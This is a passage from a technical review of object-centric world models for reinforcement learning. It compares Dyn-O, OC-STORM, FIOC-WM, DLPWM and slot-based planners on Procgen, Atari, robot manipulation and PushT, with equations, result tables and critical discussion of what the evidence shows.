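The masks helped in three of the games but not in StarPilot, and the slots in CoinRun were poor even with masks always available. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to "distilling from SAM2". So Dyn-O's ability to find objects comes partly from SAM2, a model that learned to outline objects elsewhere, even though nobody labelled the objects in these games.

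### Predicting slots

To predict the next frame, Dyn-O first adds information about the action and the other slots to each slot, since what happens to a small fish depends on whether the player is next to it. A state-space model, a type of recurrent network that handles long sequences well, then updates a separate memory for each slot, and another network predicts the slot's next vector from that memory. All slots share the same networks, so the networks don't have to learn about each fish separately.

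The training error for slots adds up the differences between predicted and actual vectors:

$$\sum_{k} \lVert \hat{z}^{\,k}_{t+1} - z^{k}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

This pairs slots by number, so if two fish trade slots between frames, a perfect prediction counts as an error, and each slot's memory now belongs to the wrong fish. Dyn-O starts its slots from learned vectors instead of random ones, which may help keep each object in the same slot, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often objects switch slots. Locatello and colleagues point out, however, that a model with a separate learned starting vector for each slot can't add slots at test time, so it has no room for more objects than its designers allowed for.

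### Unseen levels

Procgen is a set of 2D games in which a program generates the levels. For each of seven games, Wang and colleagues used a trained policy to record a million transitions from the first 200 levels. They trained the models on these transitions, then had them predict 20 steps ahead in 500 levels outside the training data.

The researchers compared Dyn-O with DreamerV3, which received the same Cosmos features, and with a version of Dyn-O that treated each of the 196 patches as a slot. Both alternatives are scene-level models. These are the average scores at the twentieth step:

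| Measure | DreamerV3 | Dyn-O with patches | Dyn-O with object slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, perceived difference (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| FVD, difference in video statistics (lower is better) | 692.5 | 538.4 | 361.3 |
| SSIM, similarity of structure (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PSNR, pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 15.70 | 16.10 | 16.34 |

The averages match the individual scores for six games. The seventh, Jumper, has no individual scores.

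The patch version is the more useful comparison because it has the same dynamics network. The object version's FVD is a third lower, and it uses far fewer vectors. However, only the object version learned from SAM2's masks, so the gain could come from dividing the scene into objects or from the extra information about where they are.

The results also vary a lot between games. In Dodgeball, patches did almost as well as objects, with an LPIPS of 0.15 against 0.14, while DreamerV3 scored 0.42, so most of Dyn-O's lead there must come from another part of its design. StarPilot gives better evidence for objects, since the object version scored 0.22, DreamerV3 0.37 and the patch version 0.50. In CaveFlyer, DreamerV3 beat Dyn-O on three of the four measures.

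Slots alone don't guarantee better results, either. Wang and colleagues also tested Dreamweaver, an earlier object-centric world model, in BigFish and StarPilot, and it did worse than DreamerV3 on every measure in both games.

It is harder to say how much of this is transfer, because Wang and colleagues give no prediction scores for the 200 training levels, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap. Dyn-O may lose less accuracy than DreamerV3 when the levels change, or it may predict better on all levels. The new levels also belong to the same games, so this tests new arrangements and scenery but not new rules.

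All four measures assess how the predicted video looks. A projectile of 8 × 8 pixels covers about 0.1 per cent of a 224 × 224 frame, so a model could lose track of it and still score well, even if the projectile is about to end the game. Some sample predictions suggest that Dyn-O can keep track of small objects. In one from BigFish, it tracks each fish until the fifteenth step, while the other two models lose several small ones before the tenth. But these are individual examples, and the researchers didn't use the model for planning or to train an agent.

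The Dyn-O paper reports one test that measured reward, comparing a model-free policy trained on the frozen slot encoder's output with one trained on raw Cosmos features. The policy trained on slots earned more in all three games: 7.67 against 0.90 in BigFish, 19.19 against 8.80 in StarPilot, and 8.95 against 8.00 in CoinRun. Each game had only three runs, and the BigFish result varied widely (a standard deviation of 4.02). This suggests that slots are a useful input for a policy, but the policy never used Dyn-O's predictions, and it trained on unlimited levels with no separate test set.

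### Recolouring the player

Dyn-O also splits each slot into static features, which should describe what stays the same about an object, and dynamic features, which should describe what changes. These correspond to MEAD's identities and attributes, but Dyn-O learns them, and each set is a list of 256 unnamed numbers.

Two small networks produce the static and dynamic halves of each slot. Training makes an object's static features similar from one moment to the next and different from those of other objects. Without the second requirement, the network could give every object the same static features. The dynamic features must supply whatever else is needed to rebuild the slot. To keep static information out of them, another network is trained to predict whether a static half and a dynamic half came from the same slot, and the dynamic features are trained to make that prediction difficult.

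Wang and colleagues tested the split by swapping the player's static features between two starting scenes and predicting the next 30 steps. The player's colour changed, but its movements and the rest of the scene stayed nearly the same. Swapping the floor's static features changed only the floor's colour. A person can thus alter one property of one object and see the effect, which would be difficult with DreamerV3's latent state. However, Wang and colleagues published only a few examples and did not report how often a swap works.

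A second test measured what each half contains. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict an object's colour and position in CoinRun, with each property divided into ten ranges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Input to the classifier | Red | Green | Blue | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slot | 83.5 | 81.7 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
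| Static features | 67.3 | 70.9 | 81.7 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Dynamic features | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 78.1 | 75.2 |
| Random features | 25.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 | 29.3 | 28.3 |

A linear classifier can find little about position in the static features. The dynamic features are less cleanly separated, since the classifier can predict colour from them correctly nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter for random features. The researchers also tested for an object's area, but random features already scored 73.3 per cent, so that result is weak evidence of how well the features are split.

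Static features also aren't limited to appearance. If a fish always swims at the same height, its height is static, so swapping its static features to recolour it might also move it.

Wang and colleagues chose games in which colour has little effect on what happens, and left out Plunder because the colour of a ship is critical. In the games they chose, it makes sense to change an object's appearance while keeping its behaviour. In a game where red potions heal and blue ones poison, the same change would produce a blue potion that heals, and an agent trained on such predictions would wrongly learn that blue potions are safe.

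The split makes the state somewhat easier to interpret, because a reader knows roughly which half holds colour and which holds position. But the transition rules still aren't readable, because a neural network predicts how the fish will move, and nobody can inspect it for a missing condition as they could with the Minecraft operators.

### Finding objects somewhere new

Dyn-O trains a separate encoder for each game, so its results don't show whether an encoder trained on BigFish could find the ships in StarPilot. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024) tested a related kind of transfer on still images. It evaluated slot-based models on eight datasets, from rendered shapes to photographs, without retraining them for each one.

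Models trained on photographs also worked on rendered scenes, but those trained on rendered scenes did poorly on photographs. Adding more images of the same kind improved zero-shot performance until it levelled off at around 16,000 images. The researchers then adapted a pretrained image network to the task using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. On most of the other datasets, the adapted network separated objects about as well as a version trained on that dataset, and on two it did better.

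This is encouraging, but Didolkar and colleagues chose the number of slots to suit each dataset, which required knowing roughly how many objects to expect. (*MetaSlot* (2025) is one attempt to remove the fixed number.) They also scored only the masks, and a slot can cover exactly the right pixels but still leave out something a world model needs, such as which way a fish is facing. They left tests of usefulness to later work, and none of their datasets came from video games.

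Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing slot methods are too sensitive to low-level features and lack higher-level information about what an image shows. If so, a change of colour or texture could still disrupt the object mapping. Their additions improved several slot models on simulated and real images.

### Slots or segmentation models?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that researchers no longer need slots to separate objects, because segmentation models do it better. They compared the two on MOVi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects each. The best slot model, from Didolkar and colleagues, scored 71.1 for separating objects and 29.9 for how closely its masks fitted them. The segmentation model HQES scored 87.2 and 63.8 without training on these scenes.

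HQES was trained on 151,000 images with human-made outlines, while slot models learn without such outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to insist on unsupervised learning when models like HQES are available.

Didolkar and colleagues had already noted that slots have the advantage of describing each object as well as outlining it. Rubinstein and colleagues instead describe each object by cutting it out and passing it through an ordinary image network. That works for photographs, but a world model would have to do it for every object in every frame, and also match the objects from one frame to the next. Dyn-O is a compromise between the two approaches. It uses a segmentation model to train its slots, which take less computation during play. Its results also suggest that segmentation isn't solved for every kind of image, since constant access to SAM2's masks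 still gave a score of only 0.33 in CoinRun.

A system with better masks must still work out which objects matter. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier about the type of bird. Given the whole image, the classifier was right on 83.6 per cent of the hardest group of pictures. Cutting out the bird with HQES raised this to 96.0 per cent, but only when the researchers used the correct answer to pick the cut-out. When the system picked the cut-out itself, accuracy was 86.8 per cent. An agent in a game has no correct answer to use, so it would have to learn from experience which objects to attend to.

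Rubinstein and colleagues also examined the wider case for object-centric learning and found "a consistent lack of empirical evidence" that it improves sample efficiency. Dyn-O doesn't provide that evidence, because its researchers trained every model in the prediction test on the same million transitions and didn't compare the models on less data.

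## Policies trained on learned object models: gains and a failure in robot manipulation

Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on Dyn-O's predictions, so their experiments don't test whether predicting objects well leads to acting well. Most researchers who have trained policies on object-centric world models report gains over scene-level models, usually in the environments where the agents trained. In simulated robot manipulation, FIOC-WM beat DreamerV3 in all seven of its transfer tests, by between 1 and 17 percentage points. DLPWM reconstructed unfamiliar objects well, but policies trained on it struggled to grasp a cube and did worse than DreamerV3.

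### Faster learning from a few annotated frames

Many scene-level world models learn by reconstructing the image, and a large background contributes more to the reconstruction error than a small object. STORM, a transformer-based world model, had this problem in the action game *Hollow Knight*, where it reconstructed the scenery accurately but lost the player and the boss.

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, add object representations to the world model STORM to make OC-STORM. A person outlines the important objects in six frames of each Atari game, or twelve frames for each *Hollow Knight* boss. Cutie, a pretrained video segmentation network, then tracks each object and represents it as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The world model also receives a small image of the whole screen, so OC-STORM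 is partly object-centric and partly scene-level.

The researchers tested it on Atari 100k, which limits an agent to 100,000 steps of experience in each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 per cent and a human player gets 100 per cent.

| Model and measure | Without objects | With objects |
|---|---|---|
| STORM, mean | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| STORM, median | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| STORM, 13 games where segmentation finds every relevant object | 147.7% | 186.2% |
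| STORM, other 13 games | 80.8% | 83.4% |
| DreamerV3, mean | 106.6% | 119.4% |
| DreamerV3, median | 33.2% | 42.6% |

Adding objects raised STORM's score in 18 games and lowered it in seven. The mean gain is larger than the typical gain because *Krull* alone, which rose from about 461 to 760 per cent, accounts for more than half of it. Some scene-level models have higher means, including DIAMOND with 145.9 per cent, though DIAMOND used about 15 times as much computing time. The results show that adding objects can improve a given world model, especially where the segmentation works.

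In *Hollow Knight*, with about three hours of play per boss, OC-STORM had a higher average return than STORM against all six bosses. Its win rate was higher than STORM's against one boss (48 per cent versus 5) and another (100 per cent versus 67), but lower against a third (55 per cent versus 70). Neither agent beat the hardest boss in that time.

The objects must be ones Cutie can track. It sometimes loses track when two enemies look the same. Zhang and colleagues also found no good way to represent walls and tunnels as objects, which is one reason they kept the whole image. In *Breakout*, an agent that received only object vectors sometimes did worse when these included the brick wall, probably because Cutie treats the wall as one object and doesn't detect the loss of a single brick.

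Every agent played the game it had trained on, so this is evidence of sample efficiency, not transfer. It provides some of the evidence Rubinstein and colleagues found lacking, although the objects were identified using human-drawn outlines and a pretrained segmentation network.

Two agents that find their slots without human-provided outlines have had similar success, again in their training environments. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) trained STICA on eight navigation tasks, where it averaged 5.49 times PPO's score, compared with 4.06 times for DreamerV3. ObjectZero, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, lifted a block with a robot arm slightly better than DreamerV3 and about as well as EfficientZeroV2, a scene-level model that also plans with tree search.

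### A model of which objects interact

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Lippe and Magliacane, 2025) describes FIOC-WM (Factored Interactive Object-Centric World Model), which separates a scene into objects and estimates which of them are affecting each other at each moment.

A pretrained image network first turns the camera image into features, and slot attention groups these into slots. Another network compresses each slot into a short latent state and splits it, as Dyn-O does, into static features $c^i$ and dynamic features $d^i$. FIOC-WM then assumes that each object changes according to

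$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t, \epsilon_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j, \delta_t).$$

The first term is what object $i$ would do by itself, given the action $a_t$. The sum adds the effect of every object $j$ that is interacting with object $i$, and $\epsilon_t$ and $\delta_t$ represent randomness. Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a kettle, with a microwave nearby. Until the arm touches the kettle, the kettle's sum does not include the arm. Once the gripper closes on the handle, the sum includes the arm's effect, and the kettle starts to move with the arm. The sum never includes the microwave, because it doesn't interact with the kettle.

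The set $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ comes from an interaction graph, a table of ones and zeros with an entry for each pair of objects at each step. Nobody labels the interactions, so the model has to infer them. In the version used for the robot policies, a network estimates the probability that each pair of objects is interacting. Training favours graphs that help predict what happens next.

Feng and colleagues also tried a statistical test that makes the idea easier to see. To decide whether object $i$ affects object $j$, it compares two predictions of $j$'s next state, one made with $i$ included and one without it:

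$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t \setminus s^i_t, a_t)}\right]$$

If the model gives the kettle's actual next state a probability of 0.8 with the arm's position as input and 0.4 without it, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. The researchers set the threshold for a link between 0.02 and 0.15, depending on the environment, so an average of 0.69 would count as an interaction.

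The agent uses the graph to divide a long task into steps. An upper policy chooses the next target graph, changing one link at a time. To put the kettle on the stove, it would first choose a link between arm and kettle, then one between kettle and stove. A lower policy selects the movements that produce each link. The agent also gets a bonus for choosing a variety of interactions, which encourages it to explore.

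The lower policy starts learning before the agent begins its task, from the same recordings used to train the world model. In the robot environments, these were 2,000 episodes played by trained DreamerV3 policies. FIOC-WM therefore began with examples of competent behaviour, and the comparison of how quickly each agent learns does not count the training and data collection needed to produce them.

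### New colours, more cubes and new sequences

The transfer tests use four simulated environments. In Fetch, a robot arm pushes cubes and flips switches. In Franka Kitchen, an arm does tasks such as moving a kettle. i-Gibson has household tasks, and Libero includes putting everyday objects in a basket. Feng and colleagues compared FIOC-WM with two scene-level world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and with EIT, a model-free agent that receives separate objects. The table gives success rates in per cent.

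| What changed | Further training | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: colours of the objects | None | 91 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| i-Gibson: colour and size of a peach | 1 million steps | 79 | 62 | 65 | 70 |
| Libero: attributes of the objects | 1 million steps | 76 | 59 | 69 | 73 |
| Fetch: three cubes to push instead of two | None | 86 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Libero: seven objects instead of five, from a different set | 1 million steps | 70 | 58 | 63 | 65 |
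| Fetch: pushing and switching in one task | None | 81 | 66 | 65 | 73 |
| Kitchen: familiar jobs in a new sequence | 200,000 steps | 73 | 59 | 62 | 65 |

FIOC-WM outperformed the other agents on six of the seven generalisation tasks, although Feng and colleagues write that it does so consistently on all of them. With new colours in Fetch, both TD-MPC2 and EIT did better. Some of FIOC-WM's leads are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the Libero attribute test, for example, it was three points ahead of EIT, with standard deviations of 14 and 12 points.

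Only the Fetch tests are zero-shot. In the combined pushing and switching task, the agent also received separate rewards for the two skills, which indicated how the task was divided. In the other tests, the agent trained further, for 5 to 10 per cent of the original amount. These tests had no control agent trained from scratch on the new task for the same number of steps, so fast learning could explain part of the result.

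An agent can also lead in a transfer test because it was already better at the original task. In Libero, FIOC-WM succeeded 81 per cent of the time on the first training task and DreamerV3 65 per cent. With seven objects from a different set, FIOC-WM's lead shrank from 16 points to 12, so its success rate fell more than DreamerV3's. Fetch gives stronger evidence of transfer, because all four agents had succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time on the separate pushing and switching tasks.

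The clearest test varied only the number of objects in Fetch. Agents trained with three objects and then worked with six or eight, while FIOC-WM's world model stayed fixed.

| Objects | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 93 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| 6 | 81 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| 8 | 70 | 44 | 53 | 62 |

FIOC-WM was the worst of the four with three objects and the best with eight. The counting argument predicts this kind of transfer. But EIT, which has no world model, did nearly as well, so most of FIOC-WM's advantage over DreamerV3 may come from giving the policy separate objects, and less from modelling how they move and interact.

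FIOC-WM's lead doesn't seem to come from its pretrained image features. When Feng and colleagues gave DreamerV3 features from the same kind of network, its success rate rose by only two to four points on three training tasks and stayed below FIOC-WM's. They didn't repeat the transfer tests with these features.

They also removed parts of FIOC-WM one at a time in Libero. DreamerV3's scores on the same tasks are in the last row.

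| Version | Training task | Seven different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FIOC-WM | 81 | 70 |
| No split between static and dynamic features | 77 | 64 |
| Lower policy not trained in advance | 69 | 59 |
| World model trained on random actions | 64 | 48 |
| Every object linked to every other | 63 | 52 |
| No bonus for variety | 62 | 50 |
| No upper policy | 58 | 42 |
| DreamerV3 | 65 | 58 |

Linking every object to every other, which makes the graph useless, lowered scores by 18 points on both tasks. The graph therefore helped the agent act, but it didn't help more when the objects were different. Four versions of FIOC-WM did worse than DreamerV3 on both tasks, even though they still divided the scene into objects. FIOC-WM's success depended on good recordings and a policy built around interactions, as well as on dividing the scene into objects.

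### Reading an interaction graph

The graph shows which objects affect each other in the model, and when. A link between the kettle and the light switch would be an obvious mistake. The upper policy's choices are also graphs, so a reader could see, before the arm reaches the kettle, that the agent intends to grasp it. Dyn-O's predictions don't explicitly show which objects affect each other.

A link in the graph can show that the arm affects the kettle, but not whether the model predicts that the kettle will rise, slide or fall over, because a neural network, $f_{\text{inter}}$, computes the effect. The objects are also unnamed slots, so someone has to identify them before the graph can be interpreted.

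Feng and colleagues checked the graphs in Sprites-World, a simple environment of moving shapes where the true interactions are known. Their error score, which is zero for a perfect graph and rises with the number of wrong links, was 0.09 with three objects and 0.27 with nine. When they tested the trained model with new object attributes and with more objects, the score rose only slightly, to 0.30 with nine objects and 0.32 with ten. So the method of finding links transfers fairly well, but it makes many errors in crowded scenes even in the conditions it was trained on. Because few objects interact at any one moment, an empty graph might also score quite well, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

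Graphs inferred from a network's attention weights scored worse, between 0.41 and 0.50 in the same nine- and ten-object tests. People often use attention weights to judge which things a network relates to each other, and these scores are a reason to be careful about doing so.

Feng and colleagues did not run this check in the kitchen or household environments, where a reader would be more likely to need the graph, and they did not study whether people could use it to predict what the robot would do. They also say that their interaction models generalise mainly to object categories seen in training. A new kind of tool might therefore have misleading links in the graph as well as an unreliable slot.

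### Particles with named parts

DLPWM, which Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, built to test whether separated object features improve policies, has a state that is easier to read than a set of slots. It describes the image with latent particles, each of which keeps different properties in different places. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Particle World Models*, give the definition

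$$z = [z_p, z_s, z_d, z_t, z_f].$$

| Part | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Position $z_p$ | 2 numbers | Where the particle is in the image |
| Scale $z_s$ | 2 numbers | The width and height of the area it covers |
| Depth $z_d$ | 1 number | Which particles it appears in front of |
| Transparency $z_t$ | 1 number, from 0 to 1 | How visible it is |
| Appearance $z_f$ | A longer vector | What that part of the image looks like |

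The way the decoder uses these parts fixes their meanings. The decoder turns the appearance vector into a small picture with a mask, resizes it according to the scale, and places it at the given position. Depth determines which picture is on top where two overlap, and transparency can fade a picture out. A separate particle supplies the background. The network learns all this by reconstructing images, without labels.

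Anyone can read a particle's position directly, without the classifiers that Dyn-O's features needed. But the labels can be misleading. "Depth" gives only the order in which the decoder draws things, not their distance from the camera, which a robot would need to pick something up.

DLPWM extends an earlier particle model for video prediction by conditioning the next-state predictor on the robot's action, adding a network that predicts reward, and training a policy on imagined rollouts. It uses DreamerV3's method to train the policy, so comparing it with DreamerV3 isolates the world model better than the FIOC-WM tests do, although DLPWM's policy still needs an extra aggregator to combine the particles into one vector.

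### Reaching the cube but failing to lift it

The main task was to reach for a cube on a table, grasp it and lift it. To test transfer, Ferraro and colleagues also built an environment with three shapes (a cube, a ring and an L-shaped block) in three colours. They trained on seven of the nine combinations and tested on the other two. Whichever two are held out, every shape and colour still appears in training, so the test covers only new pairings of familiar properties.

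The table gives LPIPS, the measure of perceived difference used for Dyn-O, where lower is better.

| Images | Redrawing: DreamerV3 | Redrawing: DLPWM | Predicting 15 steps: DreamerV3 | Predicting 15 steps: DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Seven training combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Two held-out combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

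DLPWM reconstructed the held-out objects as well as the familiar ones, and more accurately than DreamerV3 did. But DreamerV3 didn't get worse on the held-out objects either, and the two models predicted them equally well. The test was too easy to show any transfer advantage from DLPWM's particles.

The policies did much worse than these images suggest. The arm learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but then struggled to grasp and lift it, and the agent earned less reward than DreamerV3. Ferraro and colleagues had the same trouble with both kinds of aggregator they tried, a graph network and a transformer.

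The researchers ran each version only twice, a small number even for this field, and they show reward curves only for the ordinary cube task. They had hoped that separated features would help policies cope with new combinations of shape and colour, but they report no policy results for the held-out objects, so that hypothesis remains open.

To look for the cause, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the object, from ten episodes. An object lying on a table should keep the same position, scale and appearance until something touches it. In DLPWM, these values began to change about ten frames before contact, when the arm was close. This may be because the gripper hides part of the cube from the camera, and the model then assigns some of the remaining pixels to the wrong particle.

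This drift would explain the pattern of success and failure. An error of a centimetre in the cube's position makes little difference while the arm is crossing the table, but it can make the gripper miss when it closes. In their abstract, the researchers call the drift a key driver of unstable learning, but elsewhere they present this as a hypothesis, and they did not test it. They could have done so by giving the policy the cube's true position and checking whether it then learned to lift. Without such a test, the drift may be harmless, and the policy may have failed for another reason, such as settings that suit DreamerV3's latent state better than a set of particles.

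Their proposed remedy is to give the policy a moving average of each particle along with its present value. The usual form of such an average is

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, z_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a false jump of 10 pixels moves the average by 1 pixel if it lasts one frame and by about 6.5 pixels if it lasts ten. Smoothing should therefore help more with brief flickers than with the slower shift in the researchers' graph. Averaging over a much longer period should help with the slower shift too, but the policy would then react late when the cube really moved.

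The particles did make the problem easier to investigate. Because position, scale and appearance are separate, the researchers could plot each one around the moment of contact and see that something was wrong. They could not have made the same plot for DreamerV3, whose latent state has no part that belongs to the cube. The readable state was useful in practice, although it led only to a suspected cause, not a confirmed one.

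### Why one worked and the other didn't

The two projects differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | FIOC-WM | DLPWM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the image features | A pretrained network | Learned from images of the task |
| Form of an object | Slot, split into static and dynamic features | Particle with named parts |
| Interactions | An explicit graph | Left to the network that predicts all the particles |
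| Policy | Two levels, with contact as an explicit goal | One level, as in DreamerV3 |
| World model while the policy trains | Fixed | Still learning |

The policy is probably an important part of the answer. When Feng and colleagues removed FIOC-WM's upper policy, leaving object latents and a single policy much like DLPWM's, its success rate on the Libero training task fell to 58 per cent, below DreamerV3's 65 per cent. The complete FIOC-WM agent is trained in advance to grasp objects as a separate goal, whereas DLPWM's policy had to learn grasping from reward alone, at the stage of the task where its state was least reliable.

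Nishimoto and Matsubara's comparison of STICA variants on two tasks also supports this explanation. An object-centric world model alone was only marginally better than a scene-level one. Policy networks that work with separate objects added a noticeable gain, and making them concentrate on the relevant objects added a larger one. However, this can't fully explain DLPWM's results, because one of its two aggregators was also a transformer that could attend to separate particles.

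Particles themselves don't seem to be the problem. Daniel and colleagues point out that researchers have already used them successfully in reinforcement learning and in imitation learning, where an agent copies demonstrations. EIT comes from that line of work and was the strongest of FIOC-WM's rivals when the number of objects grew. The older video model behind DLPWM has to track particles from frame to frame, and Ferraro and colleagues mention that objects occasionally switched identity. Daniel and colleagues' newer model keeps a fixed set of particles and doesn't need this tracking, which might reduce the switching. They didn't test it on DLPWM's lifting task, however.

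DLPWM's world model kept changing while the policy was learning from it, but results from FIOC-WM give little reason to think this also mattered. When Feng and colleagues let FIOC-WM's world model continue to learn, most success rates changed by only a few points, some up and some down. However, FIOC-WM started from pretrained features, which may have kept its object representations more stable than DLPWM's.

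ObjectZero's result makes it harder to blame the failure on object-centric states in general. It lifted a block in the same robot simulator that Ferraro and colleagues used, and did slightly better than DreamerV3. It has no interaction graph or two-level policy, gets its slots from a pretrained, frozen network, and plans with tree search. The tasks were similar but not identical, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

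More recent work suggests that small objects and contact need special attention. In *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy*, Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) found that slots often merged a small cube with the robot or the background because the cube covered so few patches of the image. To keep the cube separate, they used SAM2's masks during training, as Wang and colleagues did for Dyn-O. They also trained a network to recognise when the robot is touching an object. Their planner uses this network's output to choose intermediate goals, such as the gripper taking hold of a handle, and a separate policy carries out the movements. The complete system outperformed the existing methods they compared it with on multi-stage tasks such as rearranging cubes.

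## A controlled comparison of object-level and scene-level planning

FIOC-WM and DLPWM differ in both their policies and their world models, so their results can't show how much dividing the scene into objects helped or hurt either agent. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) removed the policy difference by using the same planner with an object-centric world model and two scene-level ones. They then changed the colours, sizes and shapes of things, and the camera angle. The object-centric model performed best under these changes, but a scene-level model with similar pretrained image features did almost as well.

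### Two tasks and one planner

In PushT, a circular pusher has to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position and angle. An attempt succeeds if the combined position error of pusher and block is under 20 pixels and the block is within 20 degrees of its target angle. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to within 4 centimetres of a target. The world models learned without any reward from 18,500 recordings for PushT and 10,000 for OGBench-Cube. At test time, the agent receives a picture of the goal state.

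Random actions succeed 2 per cent of the time in PushT but 48 per cent in OGBench-Cube, which doesn't check where the arm ends up. A score of 74 per cent on OGBench-Cube is therefore only halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated guessing. It draws 300 random action sequences, and the world model predicts the state each one leads to. The cost of a sequence is the squared distance between that state and the state of the goal picture. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences and draws the next 300 from a distribution with their mean and spread. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, the software platform used for these tests, give the update as

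$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i \in \text{best}} A_i, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \operatorname{Std}_{i \in \text{best}}(A_i),$$

where $A_i$ is a candidate sequence and $E$ is the number kept, here 30.

Suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to push, and the right distance is 2. Candidates of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 9, 4, 1, 0 and 1. The planner keeps the best three, whose mean is 2 and standard deviation about 0.8, so its next guesses cluster around 2. In the real tests, each plan covers 25 movements. The planner does 30 rounds of this per plan, using 9,000 imagined sequences in total, and then carries out the final mean.

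### Patches, slots and a single vector

| Model | State | Source of the image features | What the planner compares with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast-WM | Four slots in PushT, three in OGBench-Cube | DINOv3, pretrained and frozen | Each slot with the goal slot of the same number |
| DINO-WM | A vector for every patch of the image | DINOv2, pretrained and frozen | Each patch with the goal patch in the same place |
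| LeWM | One vector | Learned from the task's recordings | The whole vector with the goal vector |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general-purpose image networks trained on large collections of unlabeled images. *DINO-WM* (2024) introduced the patch-based model, and its examples include plans from one starting image to several different goals.

LeWM has no such head start. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train its encoder and its predictor together, which creates a risk called collapse: the encoder could make prediction trivially easy by giving every picture the same vector. They prevent this with a second term in the training error,

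$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises a batch of vectors $Z$ when their spread is not bell-shaped in every direction, and the penalty is largest when the vectors are identical. LeWM is small, with about 15 million parameters, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models that use large pretrained networks.

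SlotContrast-WM applies slot attention to the DINOv3 features. During training, the encoder compares slots in successive frames, which encourages each slot to keep representing the same object. The planner can then compare slots that have the same number, without first matching them. Once the encoder is trained, a transformer learns to predict the slots.

### Do cleaner slots make better plans?

Researchers usually choose a slot encoder by how well its masks match the true outlines of the objects, and Nazirjonov and colleagues wanted to know whether that predicts planning success. They used two standard measures. The foreground adjusted Rand index, or FG-ARI, takes pairs of pixels that belong to objects and asks whether the slots group each pair correctly, either together or apart. If $R$ is the share of pairs grouped correctly and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the share expected by chance, then

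$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}.$$

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. Because FG-ARI ignores background pixels, a slot can extend past the edge of its object into the background without lowering the score.

Mean best overlap (mBO) does penalise masks that spill beyond an object. For each object, it takes the best-fitting slot mask and divides the area the mask and object share by the total area they cover together, then averages these scores over all objects. A mask that covers 80 of a block's 100 pixels and 20 pixels of background scores 80/120, or 0.67. The study used the video versions of both measures, which also penalise a slot for switching objects partway through a clip.

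Nazirjonov and colleagues saved the slot encoder at several stages of its training and trained a world model on each version, using the same design and planner. In PushT, planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 when quality was measured by FG-ARI and 0.94 when measured by mBO. The gains levelled off once the slots were good. In OGBench-Cube they levelled off early, probably because both measures mostly reflect the large, easily outlined arm rather than the small cube that matters for the task.

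These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the versions are snapshots of an encoder during training. Later snapshots have cleaner masks, but they probably also record positions and angles more accurately, and either change could improve the plans. A better test would compare encoders that hold equally accurate information but differ in how cleanly they divide the scene.

The one result of roughly this kind comes from *GOLeWM*, in which Donninelli and Panizon (2026) trained slots for PushT directly from pixels, without pretrained features. When they removed the part of the training that encourages each slot to pick out similar content from frame to frame, the masks overlapped more and separated objects from the background less well, but planning success fell only from 98.3 to 97.0 per cent. They trained each version just once, so the small drop means little, but the planner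 clearly worked without clean masks.

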